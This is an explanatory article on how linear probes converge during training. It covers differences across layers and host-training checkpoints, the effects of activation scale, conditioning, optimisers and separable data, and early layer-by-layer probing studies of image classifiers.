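# How linear probes converge across layers and training epochs

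## What a linear probe is and what it means for one to converge

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to test what they can read from it. For example, a probe might use a language model's activity to predict whether a sentence describes something cruel or something neutral. If the probe sorts new sentences correctly, the activity contains that distinction in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to 2015 work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

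A probe has its own weights, so it needs training, and someone has to decide when to stop. Stopping too soon gives a low score that reflects the probe's incomplete training more than the network being probed. The problem is worse when comparing layers, because probes on different layers converge at different speeds.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. For one input, the activations at one layer form a vector $h$, which may have a few dozen coordinates or many thousands. Layers are called shallow if they are near the input and deep if they are near the output.

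Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a particular structure that matters for probing. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and gives each token an initial vector, the embedding. A stack of blocks follows. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total and leave the earlier contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream after block $L$ is

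$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the feed-forward network in block $l$. A probe that reads the stream after block 12 therefore has access to whatever the embedding and all twelve blocks wrote, except for what some block has since erased. High accuracy there does not mean that block 12 did the work.

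### The probe

The network under study is the host network. The experimenter runs labelled inputs through it, records $h$ at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier to the recorded vectors and their labels. For a label with $K$ classes the probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{W_k h + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{W_j h + b_j}}.$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ has one offset per class. Each row yields a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The points where two classes have equal scores form a flat surface in activation space. Linear separability is the degree to which such surfaces divide the classes.

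Fitting the probe means choosing $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training examples, where $p_y$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. An example adds a loss of about 0.11 if $p_y$ is 0.9, and about 2.30 if $p_y$ is 0.1. The optimiser uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The gradient stops at $h$ instead of running back through every layer of the network as it does in ordinary training, so training the probe doesn't change the host network's weights or activations. If the host network has finished training, the experimenter can save the activations once and train the probe on the saved copy. This raised the speed from about 100 to about 6,000 examples per second when Alain and Bengio tried it.

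Every layer gets a separate probe, with its own $W$ and $b$. Plotting the probes' accuracies against depth gives a layer curve. Belinkov stresses that each score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the host network, and that a high score does not show that the network uses the information.

A low score also does not show that the information is missing, because a linear probe measures only what a linear function can extract. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, probed PatchTST, a forecasting transformer whose tokens are patches of 16 consecutive data points. One of their labels was volatility, meaning which quarter of the range from calmest to most variable a patch falls into. On the ETTm1 benchmark, a linear probe on the embedding reached about 39%, where guessing gives 25%. A probe with one hidden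 layer reached 99% on the same vectors because it could compute the variance.

### Data splits, stopping and scores

Because a probe can memorise examples, experimenters split the labelled data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set for choices such as when to stop, and take the final score from the test set, which should play no part in those choices. A probe step is one update of the probe's weights, and a probe epoch is one pass through its training data.

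Early stopping means ending training once performance on the validation set stops improving. The probes in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) train for at most 50 epochs, and stop sooner if the validation loss stays above its lowest value for more than three epochs. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) always trains for the full 50 epochs in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. Kim and Kim don't use a validation set. They evaluate each probe on the test set every 500 steps and report the best result, which slightly inflates the score and hides any later decline.

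Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) re-examines a seizure-detection dataset in which only 252 of 16,964 test recordings count as positive, so a classifier that always answers "no seizure" is right 98.5% of the time. The paper's main measure is instead AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

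### Three things called convergence

Papers on linear probes use "converge" for three different observations, which are quickest to tell apart by the horizontal axis of the graph. The axis can show the probe's training steps, the host network's training steps, or the depth of the layer being probed.

Convergence over probe training steps means that, with the host network and layer fixed, more training would no longer change the probe. Kim and Kim's volatility probes show that the number of steps this takes can vary widely within one network. The probe on the embedding converged almost at once, with an accuracy of 38.6% after 1,000 steps and 38.7% after 80,000. The probe after the first feed-forward network was still improving late in the run, and its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% over the same interval.

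To study convergence over host training steps, researchers save copies of the host network during its training, called checkpoints, and fit new probes to each. Reblitz-Richardson did this with 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers, using pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes for each checkpoint were trained from scratch for 50 epochs. Mean accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by host step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) also uses separate probes at different host epochs, with no shared weights. OLMo-2 may still have been changing while probe accuracy was flat, because accuracy near its ceiling no longer reflects changes in the activations. This is called saturation.

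The layer curve plots a probe's performance against depth, and it converges when further layers add little. CATS, another forecasting transformer in Kim and Kim's study, is a clear example. They measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on random labels, at six successive points in the trained network. Averaged over three labels and eight datasets, selectivity was 18.85, 21.39, 21.97, 22.65, 22.69 and 22.88 percentage points. Most of what a linear probe can find is already present at the first point.

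These claims are easy to confuse. Alain and Bengio summarise a finding by Raghu and colleagues that early layers reach their final configuration much sooner than later ones. Raghu and colleagues used a measure of correlation to compare snapshots of a network in training with the finished network. They did not measure how many steps a probe needs, but when the finding is shortened to "early layers converge first", it sounds like advice to train shallow probes for fewer epochs. The embedding probe in PatchTST did settle first, but its host network had already finished training.

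The caption of *Linear probes trained for 20 epochs* (2026), a figure from the US Geological Survey, covers both the probes' training epochs and the host network's. Each probe was trained for 20 epochs on the host network, saved after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs of its own training, and accuracy did not keep rising. This result describes the host network's progress, as measured by 20-epoch probes. The four similar scores don't show whether 20 epochs were enough for the probes to converge, since all four probes may have stopped equally short.

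A layer curve can mislead in the same way. The two PatchTST probes above differ by 31.6 points after 1,000 probe steps and by 46.7 after 80,000. Someone who drew the curve from the shorter run would attribute the 31.6-point gap entirely to depth, when it also depends on how close each probe was to convergence.

### Why convexity does not settle the matter

Fitting a linear probe is a much easier problem than training the network it reads. For one example with correct class $y$, the loss is

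$$\ell(W,b) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{W_j h + b_j} - (W_y h + b_y).$$

Because $h$ is fixed, the scores are linear in $W$ and $b$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, meaning that it curves upward or stays straight along any straight line through the space of weights. Subtracting the second term, which is linear, keeps the function convex, and so does averaging over examples. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Alain and Bengio give this as an advantage of linear probes, and are wary of adding hidden layers to a probe partly because doing so would remove this guarantee.

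The starting weights should therefore matter little. *The Confusion is Real* (2026), which uses probes of this kind to study image classifiers, reports that the probes' training was largely independent of initialisation.

Convexity does not determine how long the descent takes. The loss can be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and an optimiser with a fixed step size moves slowly along the flat ones. The shape of the loss depends on the scale of the activations and the correlations among them, which is why *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that probes on raw activations may make comparisons across layers less reliable.

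The number of epochs is a poor measure of progress because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the dataset size and batch size. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025) trained its probes for 20 epochs on 67,655 image tiles in batches of 256, which is about 5,300 updates. With a tenth of the tiles, 20 epochs would give about 530. Accuracy in the paper's runs had generally stopped improving by the end, but the researchers note that the learning rate and optimiser could affect this. They also report finding no literature on how many epochs a probe needs.

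The training loss may also have no minimum. A probe with a single weight $w$ and two training examples, one from each class, at $h = 1$ and $h = -1$, has an average loss of $\log(1 + e^{-w})$. This is 0.313 at $w = 1$, 0.127 at $w = 2$ and 0.018 at $w = 4$, and it keeps falling as $w$ grows, though accuracy is 100% throughout. The same happens whenever a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Perfect separation is common in probing, because almost any labelling of a few hundred examples is separable when each example has thousands of coordinates.

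*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Meanwhile, the boundary slowly turns towards the one with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest training examples. The boundary settles far more slowly than the loss shrinks, so a loss curve that looks flat is weak evidence that the probe has converged.

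Their analysis also shows a problem with using validation loss to decide when to stop training. If the largest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually rise, because the classifier becomes more confident in that mistake as its weights grow. This can happen even while validation accuracy improves. In an image classifier they trained, validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier was a whole network, not a probe, but the theory covers the linear case directly. They recommend monitoring validation error instead of loss. The result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser that both Kim and Kim and Reblitz-Richardson use for their probes, can converge to a different boundary.

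A penalty on large weights restores a finite minimum. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a study of language models, trains its probes to minimise the cross-entropy plus $\frac{1}{2C}\lVert W \rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $C$ is a constant set to 1. The solver, L-BFGS, uses an estimate of the curvature to choose its steps and runs for at most 200 iterations. With this kind of penalty, the experimenter can check convergence by measuring the gradient, which is zero only at the minimum. If the gradient is still large when the solver reaches its iteration limit, the solver has not converged, however many epochs or iterations it was allowed. Without the penalty, this check is less useful on separable data, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the boundary is still turning.

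## Why probes on different layers train at different speeds

Two probes with the same labels, learning rate and number of steps can be at different stages of training because they read different activations. A probe's training speed depends on how large its layer's activations are and how unevenly they spread across the directions of activation space. Both properties usually change from layer to layer, and depth affects speed only through them.

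### The rate of convergence

The simplest case is a probe with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a single weight vector $w$ and no offset. Its average loss is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top h}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Its speed depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, contains this information:

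$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\,hh^\top\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to class $+1$. Probes usually start with weights at or near zero, so $p$ is about one half for every example, $p(1-p)$ is about one quarter, and the Hessian is about $\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$. The labels determine where the minimum lies but do not affect this initial curvature. A softmax probe with more classes has the same structure with a different constant.

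Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along that direction. Let $e$ be the error along one such direction, meaning the distance still to travel to the best weights. If the loss is quadratic, the slope is $\lambda e$, so one step changes the error from $e$ to $e - \eta\lambda e$. After $k$ steps,

$$e_k = (1-\eta\lambda)^k e_0.$$

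*Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) derives this formula for a linear unit trained on squared error, where the loss is exactly quadratic. For a probe trained on cross-entropy, the formula is an approximation that works best early in training.

The error shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ in every direction, so $\eta$ must be below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If $\eta$ is between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots the minimum, but by less each time. Because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, a step size that is safe at the start stays safe. Gong and Li (2026) use this bound in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* for input vectors of length at most 1, where any $\eta$ below 8 guarantees that the loss falls at every step.

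But the curvature shrinks as the probe becomes confident, because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A probe that becomes confident therefore slows down more than the formula predicts from its starting point.

### How activation scale changes the speed

If a layer's coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero and the same root-mean-square size $r$, then $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ is $r^2$ times the identity matrix, and every direction has curvature $r^2/4$. The table uses the formula to calculate values for two hypothetical layers, both with $\eta = 1$.

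| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scale (RMS), $r$ | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Curvature, $\lambda$ | 0.0042 | 0.25 |
| Share of the error left after each step | 0.9958 | 0.75 |
| Steps to reduce the error to 1% | about 1,090 | about 16 |
| Upper limit on the step size | about 473 | 8 |

If both probes were stopped after 100 steps, the late-layer probe would have converged, but the early-layer probe would still have about 65% of its initial error. Measured probe performance could therefore rise with depth even if the two layers were equally informative.

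Scale has such a large effect because small activations both produce small gradients and need large weights to produce the same scores. Multiplying every activation by $r$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $r^2$, for the full logistic loss as well as the quadratic approximation. For $r = 0.13$, the effective learning rate is 59 times smaller. The step counts in the table differ by a factor of 68 rather than 59 because the late probe takes such coarse steps. With $\eta = 59$, the early probe would also finish in about 16 steps, so the gap comes from giving both layers the same learning rate.

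In transformers, activation scale often grows with depth, as it does in OLMo-2, because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Under a shared learning rate, this tends to make probes on shallow layers train slowly. They don't always finish last, because a probe also converges quickly when no linear function of the activations predicts the label. In that case the best weights are close to zero, and the probe starts close to them.

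### Steep and flat directions within a layer

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The steepest direction, with curvature $\lambda_{\max}$, limits the step size. The flattest direction with nonzero curvature, $\lambda_{\min}$, determines how long training takes. The ratio of these curvatures, $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, is the condition number. On a quadratic loss with step size $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, the steepest direction converges in one step. When $\kappa$ is large, the flattest direction needs about $4.6\kappa$ steps to reduce its error to 1% of its initial value.

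Goh's 2017 essay *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best constant step size, $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, which multiplies the slowest-shrinking error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ at each step. Momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to the current one, lowers this factor to $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$. With a condition number $\kappa$ of 100, momentum would reduce the number of steps needed to shrink the error to 1% of its initial value from about 230 to about 23, though choosing the best settings requires knowing the curvatures.

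Because curvature varies across directions, a training curve often drops sharply as the probe learns the steep directions, then flattens well before the probe has converged. The probe learns a label late if the label depends on a direction in which the activations vary little, so two labels can take very different times to learn on the same layer. Goh also notes that the slowest directions are the most sensitive to noise, which is why stopping early can help a classifier on new data, so a probe that hasn't converged isn't necessarily less accurate than one that has.

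Activations with a nonzero mean can make the condition number large, but this is easy to fix. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla considered $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean $m$ and variance $v$. With plenty of data, one eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ is $dm^2+v$ and all the others are $v$. With 1,000 coordinates, a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the condition number is 251. Subtracting the mean from every coordinate reduces it to 1. Activation functions that never give negative outputs create this problem because their average output is above zero.

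The number of training examples matters too. Coordinates that are independent in principle look correlated in a small sample. If there are $a$ examples per coordinate, the eigenvalue limits that Le Cun and colleagues give for centred inputs imply

$$\kappa = \left(\frac{\sqrt a+1}{\sqrt a-1}\right)^2.$$

The condition number is 9 with four examples per coordinate and about 480 with 1.2. It goes to infinity when the number of examples equals the number of coordinates. In simulations of a linear unit with 100 inputs, training was slowest at about 100 examples. Layers of different widths can therefore have different condition numbers even on the same dataset.

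A few very large coordinates can make a deep layer's probe train more slowly than an early layer's. Suppose the late layer in the table has 1,000 coordinates, one of which has an RMS of 50 instead of 1. The layer's overall RMS rises only from 1.0 to about 1.9, but its largest curvature rises from 0.25 to 625, so the step size must be below 0.0032. At $\eta = 0.0016$, the other 999 coordinates need about 11,500 steps to reduce their error to 1%, roughly ten times as many as the early layer needs at $\eta = 1$.

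The order reverses only if each layer's probe has its own learning rate. If both probes used 0.0016, the one on the early layer would need about 680,000 steps. The average activation scale is therefore not enough to predict which probe will finish first.

### What Adam changes

Most recent probing studies use Adam or a variant instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Kingma and Ba, who introduced the optimiser in *Adam* (2014), point out that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels. The learning rate sets an approximate upper limit on how far each weight moves in one step.

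This removes one of the two effects of scale. Small gradients no longer mean small steps, but a probe on a layer with small activations still needs large weights, which take more steps to reach. In the example, the two activation scales differ by a factor of $1/0.13$, or about 7.7, so the early layer's probe needs weights about 7.7 times as large. Adam should therefore reduce the gap from a factor of about 59 to about 7.7. This is a rough estimate, since Adam also takes smaller steps when successive gradients disagree.

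The same reasoning applies within a layer. For the coordinate with an RMS of 50, Adam reduces the imbalance with its neighbours from 2,500 to about 50. But because Adam rescales each weight separately, it can't correct for correlations between coordinates, which create steep and flat directions that involve many weights at once.

### When the training classes are separable

The formula for the rate assumes that there is a minimum to reach, and separable classes provide none unless there is a penalty on large weights. Soudry and colleagues show that, for a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

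$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The logarithm arises because an example with a large score $s$ on the correct side of the boundary contributes a gradient roughly proportional to $e^{-s}$. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient because their scores are lowest, and they turn the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. But their scores also rise, so each further increase in the weights takes exponentially longer.

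The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the difference between the probe's current direction and its final one shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, while the difference in direction only halves. Here too, a layer with activations 0.13 times as large follows nearly the same path about 59 times more slowly.

Accuracy can stop changing long before the weights do, because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary each example falls on. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 of training Soudry and colleagues' image classifier, the size of the weights grew from 25.9 to 27.5 and the training loss fell by more than two thirds, but the validation error barely changed.

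*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) notes that getting within a distance $\gamma$ of the maximum-margin direction takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\gamma$. It also cites Shamir's proof that a classifier can generalise well much sooner, because it already has a large enough margin on most of the data. Someone who only wants a probe's accuracy therefore has little reason to keep training until the weight vector stops changing direction. Training for that long matters more to someone who wants to interpret the vector itself, for instance as the direction in which a network represents a concept.

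On separable data, a learning rate too high for steady descent may make the loss oscillate at first and then fall faster than it would with small steps. Gong and Li prove that training with a learning rate of $\eta = 1/\epsilon$ can reach a sufficiently small target loss $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The exponent depends on the margin and on how many independent directions the data span.

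If the classes overlap, the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) explains that gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature at the minimum. Even below that threshold, gradient descent can fall into a permanent cycle on some datasets, depending on where it starts, as Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024) show in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*. A single high learning rate might therefore speed up the probe on a layer where the classes are separable but keep another probe from converging on a layer where they overlap.

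*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises a margin that measures the weight vector by its largest entry, whereas gradient descent maximises one that uses Euclidean length. The analysis leaves out $\epsilon$, the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero ($10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch).

Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that Adam moves towards the largest-entry boundary while the gradients are much larger than the constant $\epsilon$. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, and the boundary slowly turns towards the Euclidean one. If the learning rate decays as $1/\sqrt t$, this change in the steps happens after a time proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$, but getting close to the Euclidean boundary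 takes a time that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. The late turn can make predictions on new data better or worse, even though every training example was already classified correctly.

That result is for Adam run on the whole training set at each step, but most probes train on small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean boundary when it sees one example at a time. So two probes on the same layer can differ because of their batch sizes, however long they train.

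### Standardisation and batch normalisation

Experimenters usually correct for differences in scale by standardising the activations before training the probe. They subtract each coordinate's training-set mean and divide by its training-set standard deviation. This gives every layer an RMS of 1. It also removes the large eigenvalue that comes from a non-zero mean, and puts very large coordinates on the same scale as the rest.

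Standardisation doesn't remove correlations. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ are 1.9 and 0.1, so the condition number is 19. Even weak correlations can produce a large condition number when there are many coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the eigenvalues are 100.9 and 0.9, and the condition number is 112. Whitening, which also rotates the activations to remove their correlations, would give every direction the same variance, but it would amplify directions with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise.

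*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* standardises the activations at every layer for this reason. The study probes small models that process images and text, using simulated traffic scenes that differ in one detail, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The researchers found that the variances of individual coordinates could differ substantially between layers. They note that most earlier work, including Alain and Bengio's, used raw activations.

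They also tried several learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.5 for each probe and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, so probes on slow layers could use larger steps. They repeated the process ten times, and the standard deviation of the resulting accuracies averaged 0.02. These repeats measure random variation between runs but would not reveal undertraining that affected all ten probes equally, so the search over learning rates is the better protection against it.

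Because the probe has an offset, standardisation does not change whether the classes are linearly separable, but it can still change the final probe. Rescaling the coordinates changes the distances between examples, and so changes which boundary has the largest margin. Scale matters even more when there is a penalty on the squared weights. In the earlier example, the shallow layer needs weights 7.7 times as large to make the same predictions, so its penalty is 59 times as large. The penalty would limit that probe even if the optimiser converged perfectly.

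Batch normalisation does a similar job during training, using the mean and variance of each batch. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested it on 26 models trained on images without human labels. They used the same probe settings for every model, which is when differences in scale should matter most. Adding batch normalisation before the probe greatly raised accuracy for models such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, whose outputs were not already scaled, but made no difference for DINO. The study compared the outputs of different models rather than the layers of one, but the probe's inputs differ in scale in both cases.

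With normalised activations, linear probes ranked the models in almost the same order as a nearest-neighbour classifier (rank correlation 0.99). A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each image by its similarity to the training examples and has no weights to train, so it can't be undertrained. The agreement suggests that incomplete training did not distort how the normalised probes ranked the models.

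Marks and colleagues also tried batch normalisation in fine-tuning, where the whole network trains along with the classifier. For MaskFeat, it helped a lot on datasets that allowed few optimiser steps and only a little on those that allowed many. This is what we would expect if normalisation mainly speeds up training, since enough training can correct the scale of the network's activations. When the host network is frozen, its activations stay the same, so the probe's weights have to compensate fully for their scale.

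## The first layer-by-layer measurements in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio's 2016 experiments set the pattern for later plots of probe accuracy by layer. They trained probes throughout several image classifiers, using the labels the networks had learned to predict, and found that accuracy almost always rose with depth. Because they trained the probes on raw activations, some of the differences between layers could reflect how fast each probe trained. They were not very concerned about this, and wrote that researchers who find the measurements useful "should not worry too much about how close they are to optimality".

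### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The smallest experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The probed network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Alain and Bengio put probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step, and used 10,000 validation images to decide when to stop training each probe.

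Before the network's own training, when its weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the error fell at every probe except one, where it rose slightly.

The random layers of the untrained network reduced probe error by six percentage points, which left at most two points for training to remove. Probe accuracy that rises with depth is therefore weak evidence of learning until the experimenter has run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

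Random layers can help a linear probe by making classes linearly separable. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, prove that two random ReLU layers do this with high probability if they are wide enough. For bounded data such as images, the classes only need to be some minimum distance apart. Unbounded classes must also meet a geometric condition, and Liu and Yang give an example that violates it, where random networks of any fixed depth and width fail. The required width can grow exponentially with some features of the geometry, so the theorem doesn't predict how well a probe will do on a particular untrained network.

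For a larger test, Alain and Bengio probed a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. A block's activations form a stack of channels, and each channel records where in the image one pattern appears. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel into a single number. The probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

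| Blocks | Features after pooling | Error after first of these blocks | Error after last of these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Deeper probes had more features, but this can't explain most of the improvement. The error fell by 0.63 between the first block and the last, and 0.53 of that fall came between blocks with the same number of features. The largest fall at any one block, 0.10, came where the number of features doubled from 1,024 to 2,048, but the two earlier doublings changed the error by only 0.01 each, once down and once up.

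Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, at four moments during two weeks of training. Some of its layers have hundreds of thousands of features, so each of the 17 probes used a fixed random selection of 1,000. By the end of training, probe error decreased smoothly with depth. At the first of the four moments, every probe had an error of 100%. This result is a poor baseline for the untrained network, because guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, and an untrained probe would do no better on any network.

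The last experiment used probes to diagnose a fault. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers to classify MNIST digits, so deep that it would normally fail to train. They added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers. With this shortcut the network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, although its weights were not zero. The training loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

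### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

The rise in accuracy seems to conflict with a basic result of information theory. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

In an ordinary network, each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer, so a later layer can't contain more information about the image or its label than an earlier one. The 128-layer network is an exception because its shortcut can give the second half information that the first half has lost.

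The conflict is only apparent, because a probe measures just the information that a linear function can extract. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to react.

A small example shows how a layer can lose information and still make a probe more accurate. Suppose that an input has two coordinates, each equal to $1$ or $-1$, and that the label is whether they match. All four combinations are equally common. No straight line classifies more than three of them correctly, so a linear classifier can't exceed 75%. Now add a layer that computes

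$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2).$$

The sum $h_1+h_2$ is 2 when the coordinates match and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer can reach 100% accuracy. It can do so even though the layer maps $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ to the same point, which loses the distinction between them.

The ReLU is essential here. If a layer only computes $Ah + c$, any probe on its output is equivalent to some probe on its input, because

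$$W(Ah+c)+b = (WA)h + (Wc+b).$$

A linear step can't make classes more separable, which fits the MNIST results. The largest improvement came at a ReLU, and the one small rise in error came after the linear step of a fully connected layer, before its ReLU. If a probe's accuracy rises across a linear step, the probe must be training faster on the new activations or generalising better from them.

This explains how accuracy can rise, but not why training makes it rise. A classifier's last layer is a linear classifier, so the network can reach a low training loss only if the activations just before that layer are close to linearly separable. Earlier layers don't have to meet this condition, and Alain and Bengio describe the improvement in those layers as a by-product. It probably happens because each layer can change the activations only so much, so they must already be partly separated when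 they reach the last layers. Alain and Bengio did not explain why the improvement was so regular, and they called for further study.

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested whether a classifier needs to discard information. They built an ImageNet classifier in which every layer before the final classification step is reversible, and recovered validation images from its last activations with a relative error of about three in a million. The network's classification error rate was 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50. They then fitted linear classifiers at different depths, using 100 of the classes. The accuracy of these classifiers rose with depth, as it did in an ordinary ResNet, although the image could be reconstructed from the activations at every depth.

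Jacobsen and colleagues' method also helps to rule out slow probe training as the cause of the rise. They standardised the activations before fitting the probe. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which can't be undertrained, also improved with depth, much as the linear probe did. The evidence on information is less clear, because they averaged each channel over the image before fitting either classifier. Although the full activations contained the same information at every depth, the information in the averages differed, and the number of channels grew 64-fold between the network's first downsampling step and its last.

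### How the improvement is spread across layers

The training loss affects where a layer curve ends more directly than how it gets there. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, propose a simple rule for the path. They measure what they call separation fuzziness,

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(S_w S_b^{+}),$$

where $S_w$ describes how much examples vary around the mean of their class, $S_b$ describes how much the class means differ, and $S_b^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $S_b$. The value is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. He and Su found that, after $l$ layers,

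$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0,$$

with the same ratio $\rho$ at every layer. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, $\rho$ was 0.818. Each layer thus removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness, and 19 layers reduced it to about 2% of its original value.

In all nine networks, $\log D$ fell almost linearly with depth, with correlations between −0.997 and −1. But He and Su trained these networks on only 1,000 images, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and for each network they tried several learning rates and kept the one that best fitted the law. They measured $D$ on the training images, late in training. The law also held in larger image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG13, but it was less clear in ResNet-18. It did not appear in networks without batch normalisation, or in the language model BERT.

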